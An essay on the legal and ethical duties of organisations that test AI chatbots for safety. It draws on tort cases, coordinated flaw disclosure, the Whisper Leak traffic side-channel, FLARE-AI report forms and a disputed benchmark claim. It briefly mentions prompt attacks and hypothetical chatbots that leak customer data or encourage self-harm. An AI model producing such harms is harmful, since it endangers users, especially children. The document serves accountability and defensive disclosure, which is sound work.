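*Bell v. Hutsell*, decided by the Illinois Supreme Court in 2011, concerned a promise to monitor. Jeffrey and Sara Hutsell told their son that they would not tolerate alcohol at his party and would watch to make sure that no guest under 21 drank any. According to the lawsuit, they saw guests drinking and did nothing except ask some of them not to drive. Daniel Bell, who was 18, drank at the party, drove into a tree and died. His mother sued the Hutsells for failing to do what they had undertaken.

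The court dismissed these claims. The Hutsells had told only their son, and the lawsuit did not allege that he told anyone else, so the promise could not have changed any guest's behaviour, and events would have unfolded the same way without it. The court also thought that liability would deter people from offering help, "in effect punishing people for thinking out loud". It contrasted the case with an earlier one, in which two brothers had allegedly taken complete charge of an unconscious 16-year-old girl at their home and stopped others from calling an ambulance. The brothers could owe her a duty because they had shut out everyone else who might have helped.

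The court observed that monitoring alone did nothing to protect the guests, since the promise was meant to stop the drinking. A charity that monitors a chatbot can't control what it does, so it can protect people mainly by warning them. Its duty, if it has one, is probably to report its findings honestly and to make clear when it has stopped monitoring.

The court also quoted the Restatement's official comments, under which a volunteer may normally stop helping at any time unless the help has left the other person worse off than before it began. The lifeguard who leaves makes the children worse off because their parents have stopped watching. A charity that cancels its monthly tests makes people worse off only if somebody has dropped another precaution and doesn't know that the tests have ended.

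The American Law Institute has since replaced these provisions with sections 42 and 43 of the *Restatement (Third)*, which cover undertakings. The article *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011) notes that the *Restatement (Third)* supersedes large parts of the earlier work. Section 43, the successor to 324A, applies if the volunteer knows or should know that the service will reduce a third party's risk of physical harm. It keeps the three alternative conditions but rewords two of them. One now requires that the volunteer's carelessness raised the risk above what it would have been without the undertaking, which confirms that the comparison is with no monitoring at all. The other now also counts reliance by "another" person, so the people relying on a school's monitor might include a parent or a youth club.

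Bittakis welcomes the newer approach because it focuses on how the volunteer's conduct affected the injured person, which should encourage volunteers to think about their effect on others. Bittakis also acknowledges a drawback, which is that volunteers may find it hard to predict when they have a duty. State courts don't have to follow the new version. Arizona, for example, has rejected its general approach to duty, so a monitor's duties may depend on which state's law applies.

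### English law

English contract law generally doesn't enforce a promise made for nothing, so anyone harmed by relying on a free service usually has to sue in negligence. The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Although the defendants were police, the court applied the same rules it would apply to a private volunteer.

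Early one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall's car slid off a road on black ice. Kendall, a former road gritter, understood the danger, so he waved at passing traffic and then called the police. Three officers came, put out a "police slow" sign and swept up the debris. After an ambulance had taken Kendall away, they picked up the sign and left. About 20 minutes later a car skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both drivers. Tindall's widow argued that the police had made matters worse, because without them Kendall would have stayed and kept warning people.

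English law generally imposes liability for making someone worse off, but not for failing to make them better off. To tell the two apart, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never become involved. A rescuer who clumsily fails to save a drowning man isn't liable if the man would have drowned without the attempt. Similarly, a monitor whose careless test misses a fault usually isn't liable, because users would have faced the same fault without the test.

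But a volunteer can make people worse off by keeping others from helping. The court accepted what two legal scholars, Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw, call the interference principle. If someone knows, or ought to know, that another person needs protection and that their own conduct has discouraged or prevented somebody else from providing it, they must take reasonable steps to provide it themselves. Tindall's widow lost because the police had no reason to think that Kendall, who seemed to them to be only a victim, would have kept warning drivers.

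A monitor's duties can depend on what other people tell it. Suppose a school emails a charity to say that it has stopped testing a chatbot because the charity does it so well. The charity now knows that its tests have replaced the school's, and ending them without saying so would be much riskier than if the school had never written.

English courts also treat misleading information as a way of making people worse off. In one case that the UK Supreme Court discussed, a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have examined him within 30 minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage, and the court held that the hospital had owed him a duty of care. In another, a highway authority had painted "slow" on a dangerous road and then let the word wear away. The authority had no duty to repaint the word,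 because the road had returned to its earlier state. A monitor that stops publishing new tests resembles the highway authority, but it is much more like the receptionist if it leaves its status light green.

A defendant can also owe someone a duty by assuming responsibility for them, which means promising through words or conduct to protect them. Often, the person must also have relied on the promise. Tindall's widow couldn't establish a duty this way because the police had never communicated with her husband, and a user who had never heard of the charity testing their chatbot could rarely do so either.

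### Whether it is fair to expect more of those who help

In the blog post *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), Jai Dhyani described and rejected the common belief that whoever observes or gets involved in a problem is to blame for it, even if they make it slightly better. The name plays on a theory in quantum mechanics in which observing a particle changes it.

In one of Dhyani's examples, New York City randomly chose homeless applicants for a support programme in 2010 and tracked those who missed out as a control group. The programme was already helping as many people as it could, so the study deprived nobody of a place. The Manhattan borough president still accused the city of treating vulnerable people as guinea pigs. In another example, the company BBH Labs paid 13 homeless volunteers $20 a day, plus donations, to offer wireless internet at a festival in Austin, Texas. Critics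 condemned BBH Labs, but not the many other companies that did nothing for homeless people that day.

The worry for AI is that a charity that tests ten chatbots and misses a fault in one will be blamed more than all the charities that tested none. Lawsuits would make this worse. *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (Rathi, 2026) quotes a newer version of the argument by Elias Kunnas. He sees the same problem wherever action creates liability but inaction doesn't, and gives tort law in English-speaking countries as an example.

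The best reply is that a monitor takes on extra duties by leading others to rely on it, not merely by getting involved. The researchers' tracking had not led New York's control group to give up other help, and BBH Labs' volunteers were better off than before. In the lifeguard's case, by contrast, the parents had stopped watching because the lifeguard was there. If BBH Labs had promised a month's work and a volunteer had turned down another job because of it, the company would have owed that person something that competitors who did nothing would not. We can then agree with Dhyani about nearly all the examples and still expect the lifeguard to give notice before leaving.

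The courts have drawn much the same line. The Hutsells and the Thames Valley police both won, even though both had handled the danger badly, so Kunnas's description exaggerates how readily the law punishes helpers. But even a successful defence could cost enough to close a small charity. The Tindall case went through three levels of court and ended ten years after the accident.

A more serious difficulty is that people rely most on the monitors they trust, so a careful charity with a good record takes on heavier duties than a careless blogger whom nobody believes. This looks like a penalty for doing the job well, but it is fairly small, because the charity has to take only reasonable care and can limit what people rely on by describing its tests accurately.

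Reliance can't explain the duty to warn about a known danger, since a person may learn of a danger that nobody expects them to look for. Dhyani's complaint has more force here, because a group could avoid the duty by not looking. But the duty applies to anyone who can easily give a warning, and monitors are just in that position more often. The duty also doesn't disappear because others know about the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *More Drowning Children*, a blog post that discusses Dhyani's idea, gives the example of a child drowning in front of one possible rescuer and 1,000 people who have all said they won't help. The presence of those 1,000 people doesn't reduce the rescuer's duty. Similarly, a researcher who knows that nobody else has reported a dangerous flaw can't excuse silence by pointing out how many others have seen it.

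### Working duties

A monitor should state exactly what it tested and when, so that people know how far they can rely on the result. A useful statement might read: "We held 40 conversations in English with the free version on 3 March, posing as 13-year-olds. We did not test voice calls." Shaffer Shane and colleagues did something similar by giving the dates of their data collection and making clear that the data came only from X. A monitor that runs a continuing service should also make old results expire automatically. If a status light turns grey after a week without a test, it can't mislead anyone for long, even if the monitor has run out of money and staff.

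A monitor should also use methods good enough for the claims it makes. A volunteer with a laptop doesn't have to match a laboratory's methods, but shouldn't call a chatbot safe for children after ten conversations. Competence includes not damaging the service for other users. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study of weaknesses in nine commercial language models, limited its requests to ten a second to avoid disrupting service.

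The people whose conversations a monitor collects need protection because they bear the risk and usually gain nothing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used posts that people had chosen to make public, removed usernames, display names and account numbers, and analysed the posts only with language models whose providers don't keep the text for training. These steps are sensible, but they don't make anybody anonymous, because anyone can paste a distinctive sentence into a search engine and find the original post. A monitor that wants to quote a sensitive conversation should therefore paraphrase it or ask permission.

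When a monitor declares its funding and other interests, readers can decide how far to trust its findings. One reader of Dhyani's post objected that people who profit from a problem have a reason to keep it going. Dhyani replied that the same is true of doctors and disease, but accepted that private prisons might be a real example. Monitors face a mild form of this temptation, since alarming results bring in more donations than reassuring ones. Publishing clean results as well as failures is a good safeguard.

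A monitor needs to correct its errors because people keep acting on a result long after it is published. The correction should reach the people who saw the mistake. If a charity wrongly told 5,000 parents by email that a chatbot was safe, a footnote on its website isn't enough. A false accusation needs a correction as prominent as the accusation, whether or not the company has a claim for defamation.

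Finally, a monitor that stops should announce it early enough for others to take over. If a school needs a term to arrange its own tests, the charity should give it a term's notice if it can. This matters especially for outside monitors, many of which depend on short grants and know months ahead that they may have to stop. Announcing the end takes little effort, and it would have been enough to meet the lifeguard's duty.

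### Whom to tell about a flaw

A monitor that finds a flaw should normally first tell whoever can fix it, then publish after an agreed or announced delay. Security researchers have used this practice, called coordinated disclosure, for decades. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders has made software companies release fixes much faster.

It is often unclear who can fix a flaw in an AI system. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, discussed a flaw in a model that many businesses build into their products. He saw no settled rule on whether to tell the developer, the deployers or both. Suppose users can get a bank's chatbot to reveal customers' details. The bank can switch the chatbot off immediately. The developer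 may need weeks to repair the model, but the repair would protect every other business that uses it. The monitor should tell both on the same day, unless it can show that the fault lies in the bank's own software.

Some findings should go to someone other than the company first. If a conversation shows that a person is in immediate danger, the monitor should contact emergency services or someone close to that person. If a system produces sexual images of children, keeping the evidence or sending it to the company may itself be a crime. The monitor should go straight to an authorised body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, and follow its instructions.

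Longpre and colleagues examined twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on child abuse material, and three of the twelve accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers they consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some channels accept only certain kinds of flaw. Google, for instance, defined four types of prompt attack but accepted only three in its reward programme, and sent complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A charity that wants to report a chatbot for encouraging anorexia may therefore find that the company's best-organised channel is meant for security flaws.

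This is partly because companies were slow to adapt their policies. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found that academics showed in 2016 how to copy a model through its public interface, but no company's policy mentioned AI until Tripadvisor's did in late 2018.

### What a flaw report contains

Longpre and colleagues built a form, FLARE-AI, to solve some of these problems. It follows a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, in defining a flaw broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a system to violate a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw doesn't need to involve an attacker or to have harmed anyone yet.

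The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and sends the reporter to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, although a reporter can fill in up to 30. An invented report about a companion chatbot might contain the following:

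| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model and version; phone app, not the website; account in Ireland |
| Time | 3 March, 21:40, with a link to the conversation |
| What happened | After 60 messages, the chatbot helped a 14-year-old to hide an eating disorder |
| What should have happened | The chatbot should have refused and suggested where to get help |
| How often | In 7 of 20 repeated conversations |
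| Who could suffer harm | Children, physically and psychologically |
| How to reproduce it | The full set of prompts, attached |
| Plans for publication | In 30 days; two other developers informed |

The details in the first row matter because the same model can behave differently in an app, on a website and inside another company's product. Developers told the team that they need to know the version, the route of access and the location, but most existing forms collect only the model's name. The frequency matters because chatbots don't give the same answer every time, so an engineer who tries the prompts once and sees a harmless reply may wrongly close the case.

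The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that reporters wanted a short form while companies wanted a detailed one. The compromise looks sensible, but the researchers haven't yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. A better form also doesn't make a company act on the reports it receives, or provide the legal protection for good-faith reporters that the researchers also consider essential.

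### Flaws that several companies share

A trick that defeats one company's chatbot often works on its competitors' chatbots too. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with each other, so whoever discovers the flaw has to tell every company separately. FLARE-AI can send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would do this routinely. Organisations would subscribe to the subjects that concern them, so Meta, for example, might receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

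*Whisper Leak* (2025) shows how much work it currently takes to report a flaw to AI providers. The attack lets someone who can see a user's encrypted internet traffic guess the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November.

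Telling all the companies also makes it harder to keep the flaw secret. If each of 28 companies had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98²⁸, or about 43%. One company's repair may also reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against companies that haven't fixed it. So the monitor should give all the companies the same publication date and not wait for the slowest, because a company that never replies could otherwise delay publication indefinitely.

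### How long to wait

Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed amount of time to fix a flaw before they publish it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a familiar standard, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has traditionally allowed 45. Both have allowed less time in urgent cases, such as when attackers are already using the flaw. A fixed limit stops a company from repeatedly delaying publication, and it protects the researcher from accusations of favouring one company over another.

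Some AI researchers have copied this. *PrompTrend* reported the most serious weaknesses to companies within 48 hours and kept them confidential for 90 days. A strict 90-day limit would have been too short for part of the Whisper Leak repair. A company told in June would have run out of time by late September, before Microsoft had finished, but Microsoft might have worked faster under that deadline.

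The reasons for waiting 90 days before publication also apply less well to chatbots. With ordinary software, the maker writes a repair and millions of customers must then install it. A chatbot runs on the company's own computers, so a new filter can protect everyone within hours, although retraining the model may take months. It is also harder to say when a chatbot is fixed. A software flaw is usually either fixed or not, but a chatbot that gave a dangerous answer in 35% of conversations may still give it in 2% after a repair. The monitor should therefore leave enough time before publication to rerun its tests and report the new figure.

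Waiting makes sense mainly when publication would help attackers more than it helps users. Suppose a flaw harms ten people a day, and a public warning would save three of them. The monitor should wait if the warning would also let attackers harm 50 more people a day until the company repairs the flaw. But if the warning would not help attackers, then each day the monitor waits, three people are harmed whom the warning would have protected.

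Many of the failures that charities find are harmless to publish. A parent who learns that a chatbot misses signs of self-harm can take it off a child's phone that evening, and the information doesn't help anyone cause harm. For such findings, a few days' notice gives the company enough time to check the facts and respond. Immediate publication is right if the flaw is already public, as it was when Grok was posting altered photos where anyone could see them. It may also be right if attackers are using the flaw and users can protect themselves, or if the company has made clear that it won't act. Some accusations are about a company's past conduct, such as the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had ignored its own safety framework. The company should have a chance to reply to these, but it isn't entitled to a 90-day delay because there is nothing to repair.

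### What to withhold

Even after the wait, a monitor can leave out details that would help someone misuse the system. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, describes its method publicly and gives its scoring rules, summary results, and prompts stripped of their most dangerous details. The affected companies could obtain the full transcripts to make and test fixes, and academic reviewers could see them in confidence to check the work.

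If a monitor shows its evidence only to the company, the company can deny the finding and nobody else can judge who is right. A monitor that does not publish its transcripts should therefore show them to at least one competent outside reviewer with no stake in the dispute, and say that it has done so.

The researchers also withheld which company had made each model. That may be reasonable in a study of how a type of attack works. But a monitor meant to hold companies accountable for their products should usually name the company, while withholding the details needed to repeat the attack, because parents can't avoid a product they can't identify and a regulator can't question an unnamed company.

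A monitor that is keeping a flaw confidential must also withdraw any earlier statements it now knows are wrong. If its status page still shows a green light for the chatbot, parents are relying on a rating the monitor knows is wrong, and a promise of secrecy to the company doesn't excuse that. The monitor can immediately change the light to "under review", which reveals almost nothing to attackers and lets parents start taking their own precautions again.

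## When the monitoring is incomplete and harm is missed

A monitor can try hard to meet all these duties and still miss a serious harm. Suppose a charity runs monthly tests on a companion chatbot, a product designed to act as a friend or partner. Its testers pose as teenagers and hold 100 conversations, all in English, and the charity reports that it found no failures. A 15-year-old then tells the chatbot, in Spanish, about an urge to self-harm. The chatbot encourages it, and the teenager is seriously injured. How much blame the charity deserves depends on why it missed the problem.

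### Four ways to miss a harm

In this case, the tests did not cover the danger. If the charity said clearly that it tested only in English, it deserves little blame for the gap, because it was free not to test the chatbot at all. It deserves more blame if it knew that half the chatbot's teenage users wrote in Spanish and still presented its results as a guide for every parent. That would be misleading, even if testing only in English was a sensible use of a small budget.

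Now suppose the teenager wrote in English, so the danger was within scope, but the tests missed it. If the chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 400 such conversations, 100 independent tests will miss the problem about 78% of the time, however well the charity runs them. The charity can't fairly be blamed for that bad luck. But if a tester marked conversations as safe after reading only the first few messages, the charity is to blame, because a careful reader would have seen the failure.

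The charity is most to blame if it detected the failure and did not report it, because it knew about the danger and could easily have warned people. Its reasons still matter, since a short delay while the company installs a filter may protect users, but silence to please a donor does not. The charity must not publish "no failures found" while it withholds the report, whatever its reason.

Finally, harm may be missed because the monitoring has lapsed. The charity is free to stop testing, but it is to blame if it leaves an old result on display with no date, such as a status light that stays green after the tests end. Even a monthly programme leaves gaps of about four weeks, during which the company could change the model. Readers can allow for this if the charity dates its results.

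These cases can look identical from outside, because the public sees only that the charity reported nothing. An investigator would need the charity's test plan, its transcripts and the dates of its tests to tell them apart. A charity that has thrown away its transcripts will struggle to show that it never saw the failure.

### From "no problem reported" to "no problem"

A clean report is evidence of safety only if the monitor would probably have reported a problem if one existed. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot handles self-harm badly, and the charity's tests would catch and report such a fault 80% of the time. Of 100 chatbots like this one, 20 would have the fault, and four of those would pass the tests. The other 80 would also pass, assuming no false alarms. Four of the 84 that passed would be faulty, so a clean report should lower the parent's estimate from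 20% to about 5%.

English tests can't detect a fault that occurs only in Spanish, so clean results should not change the parent's estimate of how likely that fault is. The same is true of a fault that appeared after the tests stopped, or one that the charity would not have disclosed.

Some readers may ignore this limit and treat a clean report as proof of safety. Parents who see "no failures found" in a headline have the best excuse, since few will look for a note on methods. The charity can prevent most of this confusion by changing the headline to "No failures found in English". Stating the limit only on page 14 doesn't really inform parents.

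A deployer has much less excuse. A youth centre that offers the chatbot can read the whole report and knows which languages its members speak. If half of them speak Spanish, the centre is accountable for treating a test done only in English as sufficient. A regulator has even less excuse, because it may be able to demand the company's own test results. If it closes a complaint from Spanish-speaking parents by citing the charity's report, it has used the report for a purpose the charity expressly ruled out.

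The company has the least excuse, because it knows which languages its customers use and profits if they believe the product is safe. When its marketing department shortens "no failures in 100 English conversations" to "independently tested", the company is responsible for what the shorter version implies.

In general, anyone who disregards a limit clearly stated in a monitor's report should be accountable for the conclusion that results. The monitor still has some responsibility if it learns that people keep misreading its reports in the same way, because it can reword them more easily than all its readers can correct themselves.

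### The wells of Bangladesh

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered a dispute about this inference in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council*, decided in July 2006. UNICEF, the World Bank and other organisations had installed more than 4 million shallow wells in rural Bangladesh to replace dirty surface water that was causing disease and killing infants. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, water from many of the wells was free of harmful bacteria but contained arsenic. Estimates of the number of people at risk ranged from 35 million to 77 million. Nobody thought of testing the wells' water for arsenic until at least 1993.

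The British Geological Survey (BGS), part of the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), had tested groundwater in the region as part of an irrigation project. Its 1992 report went to Britain's overseas aid department. Atkins, Hassan and Dunn write in *Toxic torts* that the BGS tested for 31 trace elements but not for arsenic, which the World Health Organization's guidelines listed as a hazard in drinking water.

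Binod Sutradhar, a village carpenter, had painful lumps on his hands and feet, which he blamed on arsenic in his water. He sued NERC in London as a test case for hundreds of other villagers. Globalnyt's *Briter afviser klage over giftigt drikkevand i Bangladesh, skabt af britisk bistand* dates his village's well to 1983, so the 1992 report can't have persuaded anyone to dig it. Sutradhar argued instead that the report had led the health authorities not to take steps that would have protected him. In his view, the BGS should have tested for arsenic, or at least not given the impression that testing was unnecessary.

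To win, Sutradhar had to show that the BGS owed him a duty of care. Thompsons' *hopeless claim for arsenic poisoning*, a law firm's bulletin, sets out the three questions a court usually asks: whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties had enough "proximity", and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Proximity means a close enough relationship and has little to do with distance, so a food manufacturer can have it with a customer on another continent.

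The case never reached a full trial. The High Court would have allowed one, partly because NERC had withheld relevant documents, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the claim by two votes to one. Lord Justice Kennedy, in the majority, reasoned that the BGS had no duty or power to provide the villagers with clean water and could not even have warned them of dangers. Lord Justice Clarke, dissenting, gave weight to a Canadian specialist's evidence that Bangladesh's government relied heavily on foreign organisations to collect and analyse data. He thought the report might affect the villagers so directly that the BGS should have had them in mind when deciding what to test for and how to report the results.

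All five judges in the House of Lords sided with NERC and called the claim hopeless. The BGS had no connection with the drinking-water programme, and nobody had asked it to check whether the water was fit to drink, so it owed the people of Bangladesh no duty to test the water. The judges also rejected the idea that the report had declared the water safe. The report listed the elements the BGS had tested for and did not mention arsenic, so in their view no reader could suppose the BGS had tested for it. One judgment described the case as "bound to fall at the proximity hurdle". It added that even if the BGS had owed a duty, Sutradhar would have struggled to prove carelessness, because experts at the time thought testing for arsenic was unnecessary.

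In *Duties of care*, written on the day of the ruling, the law professor Tettenborn (2006) compared the BGS to the author of a careless textbook, who isn't liable to people harmed by its mistakes. The result is sensible, because if everyone who published a technical survey owed a duty to anyone who might be affected by how an official read it, few organisations would dare to publish one.

The judges were less convincing about how people read reports. *Poisoned Wells* (2005), a commentary on the Court of Appeal's decision, argues that the authorities reasonably and foreseeably understood the report to mean that the water was safe. The BGS had set out to study potentially toxic trace elements. A chemist who read its list of 31 elements might notice that arsenic was missing, but a busy official could easily assume that British scientists had covered the well-known poisons. The BGS replied, according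 to the Mail & Guardian, that its survey was minor and that the local authorities should have known it didn't establish whether the water was safe to drink.

A list of what a monitor tested may be enough for a court, but it isn't always enough for readers. The monitor should also name the most important things it didn't test. A Spanish-speaking family is much less likely to overlook "We did not test in Spanish" than to miss the same limitation in an accurate statement like "We tested in English."

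The ruling also left the villagers with nobody obvious to sue. Atkins and colleagues note that UNICEF has legal immunity and that about 90% of the wells are privately owned. They argue that a long enough chain of organisations in international aid lets each one deny responsibility for the people at the end. That is a serious complaint about the whole system, but it doesn't show that the BGS should have paid, because its link to the drinking water was among the weakest in the chain.

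### A cracked ship

The BGS had no control over whether anyone drank the water, but the surveyor in the House of Lords case *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995) could in practice decide whether a ship sailed. Lawyers usually call the case *The Nicholas H*, after the ship, whose hull cracked in February 1986 while it was carrying lead and zinc from South America to Europe.

The ship anchored off Puerto Rico, and the US Coast Guard persuaded its owners to call in their classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK). Classification societies set standards for ships and inspect them. A ship without their approval is too expensive to insure, and traders would not want to hire it. NKK, a Japanese non-profit founded in 1899, was the third largest classification society in the world.

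On 25 February NKK's surveyor recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. The owners objected to the expense. On 2 March, after some temporary welding, the surveyor changed his mind and passed the ship as fit to continue, and it sailed that day. The welds cracked on 3 March. The ship sank on 9 March. No one died, but cargo worth more than $6 million was lost.

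The cargo owners sued both the shipowners and NKK. The law limited the shipowners' liability according to the size of the ship, and the cargo owners settled with them for about $500,000 and pursued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million or so. To decide the legal question, the judges assumed that the surveyor's carelessness had sunk the ship. They still ruled, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

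Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, was willing to assume that the relationship was close enough, but thought a duty would be unfair. The shipowners had the main responsibility for keeping the ship seaworthy, and NKK's role was secondary. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who bought insurance on that basis. If NKK had to cover the rest of the cargo owners' losses, it would pass the cost on to shipowners, who would lose the protection those rules gave them.

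Lord Steyn also gave weight to NKK's public role. NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year to promote safety at sea, and without classification societies governments would have to do this work. He feared that the threat of lawsuits would make the societies defensive, and that they might refuse to inspect the damaged ships that most needed it. He thought the claim might have been strong if the surveyor had caused the damage directly, for example by carelessly dropping a lit cigarette into a hold full of combustible cargo.

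Lord Lloyd, who dissented, thought the surveyor's control was decisive. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship, but it was inconceivable that it would have sailed if he had stood by his original advice. Lord Lloyd found it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives were at risk, and saw no good reason to treat the cargo on the same ship differently. He did not think non-profit status should matter, since charitable hospitals also have to take reasonable care of their visitors. He noted that the court had no evidence about the cost of insurance, and he doubted NKK's claim that it might not survive such lawsuits.

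Lord Lloyd's argument about insurance is stronger, because the majority relied on untested predictions. But his reply to NKK's fears depended partly on NKK's size, and a charity with four employees could more plausibly say that one lawsuit would close it.

### A home-built aircraft

Three years later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a case about a light aircraft. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), the first defendant, Collins, bought an aircraft kit and assembled it. An inspector examined the work and certified the aircraft as airworthy, and a flying association issued a certificate of fitness for flight. But the propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed, injuring Perrett, a passenger. LawTeacher's *Perrett v Collins* (2019) adds that the crash happened on a test flight.

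The court held that the inspector and the association both owed Perrett a duty of care. It decided only whether a duty existed, so Perrett still had to prove carelessness. The association performed official functions for Britain's aviation regulator, and the aircraft could not lawfully have taken off without the certificate. Lord Justice Hobhouse thought that *The Nicholas H* had no relevance to personal injury, and that it didn't require an injured person whose claim fell within established principles to prove anything more.

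Put side by side, the three cases show which features matter, and that no single one decides the result.

| | *Sutradhar* | *The Nicholas H* | *Perrett* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the danger | None | Strong in practice | Strong in law |
| Harm | Alleged poisoning | Lost cargo | Personal injury |
| Approval needed for use | No | In practice | Yes, by law |
| Reliance by the claimant | Never knew of the report | Did not know of the survey | Could fly only because of the certificate |
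| Duty of care | No | No | Yes |

Sutradhar could show physical injury and the cargo owners could show practical control, but neither was enough for a claim to succeed. Perrett could show both. Tettenborn reports that the House of Lords used control to distinguish *Perrett* from *Sutradhar*. An authority that decides whether people may do something is in a different position from someone whose work only influences what they do.

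Reliance mattered less than one might expect. The lack of contact between NKK and the cargo owners ruled out any argument that NKK had taken on responsibility for them, but Lord Steyn didn't treat it as decisive. A passenger depends on an inspector's certificate even without reading it, because the plane can't fly unless the inspector signs. When an examiner can't stop an activity in this way, it can usually affect people only through what it tells them, so reliance matters much more.

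### The chatbot that failed in Spanish

On these tests, the charity that published clean results in English would almost certainly win if the injured teenager sued. It had no control over the chatbot, and nobody needed the charity's approval to download it. The teenager's injury was physical, which helps the case, but Sutradhar's was too, and he lost. If the charity stated that it tested only in English, a court could find, as the House of Lords did with the BGS report, that no reader could suppose the report covered anything else. An American court looking at what the charity undertook to do would probably reach the same result, because an undertaking to test in English doesn't extend to Spanish.

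The charity is nevertheless more exposed to liability than the BGS was. The BGS was studying groundwater for an irrigation project, while the charity tested the chatbot to find out whether it was safe for teenagers and expected parents to act on the results. If it had published "no failures found" without mentioning language, a parent could reasonably have assumed the result applied to their child. The family would still have to prove that an accurate report would have prevented the injury, perhaps by showing that the parents had checked the results before allowing the app.

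Now suppose the charity awards the chatbot a badge that reads "safe for teens". The House of Lords stressed that the BGS did not claim in its report to certify water as fit to drink. With the badge, the charity does certify the chatbot as safe, and for every teenager, whatever language they speak. In *The Nicholas H*, Lord Lloyd quoted an older judgment about a garage mechanic who tells a driver that a car is safe without examining it. The mechanic is liable if the car then injures the driver. A charity that awards the badge without ever testing the chatbot in Spanish has made much the same mistake.

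The charity could reply that it is a non-profit working for the public good, as NKK was. That would help it, but Lord Steyn was protecting an established system in which businesses insured their cargo. No such system divides the risk between chatbot companies and injured children. A small-print note that the charity tested only in English wouldn't help it much if parents see the badge on its own in an app store.

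The badge becomes riskier for the charity as others start to require it. If a school district allows only chatbots that carry the badge, the charity can in practice decide whether thousands of pupils use a product. That puts it in a position much closer to the aircraft inspector's, although the inspector's power came from the law. A court would be much more likely to find that the charity had a duty, especially if it had agreed to the arrangement. Before agreeing, the charity should find out which languages the pupils speak and either test in them or limit the badge to English.

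In another version, the charity awards no badge, but the company announces on its Spanish-language download page that "independent experts found no failures". The charity's report was accurate, but the company turned it into a false assurance by leaving out the fact that Spanish-speaking families most needed. The company is responsible for that advertisement as well as for building a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

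A court probably wouldn't hold the charity liable for an advertisement it didn't write or approve. Once the charity learns of the advertisement, it should ask the company to remove it and publish a correction in Spanish, because families are trusting the charity's name. The charity's position is weaker if it let the company quote the results without requiring any mention of the language. If it charged for that permission, it would no longer be an outside monitor, and parents would need to know about the payment as well as the missing tests.

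## When the monitor's finding is wrong

A monitor can also report a failure that never happened or misdescribe a real one. On 12 April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often AI models make things up, said on X that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. The model's accuracy had dropped from 83.3% in an earlier test to 68.3% in a new one, and its rank had dropped from second to tenth. According to VentureBeat, the post spread widely among programmers, some of whom already suspected Anthropic of charging the same price for a weaker product.

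The earlier test had six tasks and the new one had thirty. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that on the six tasks common to both, Claude's score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. (BridgeMind's figure for the first test was 83.3%, so he and BridgeMind were probably using different scoring measures.) Calcraft thought that one fabricated answer, in a test nobody had repeated, explained most of the swing. X users soon added a note to the post making much the same point.

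BridgeMind's comparison was bad, but the programmers were right that something had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces their complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed on 7 April. From 26 March until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for an hour. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. BridgeMind's post appeared between 10 and 16 April, when none of the three faults was active. The faults could explain its result only if it had run the test days earlier and through one of the affected products, since Anthropic found no fault in the interface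 that software developers use.

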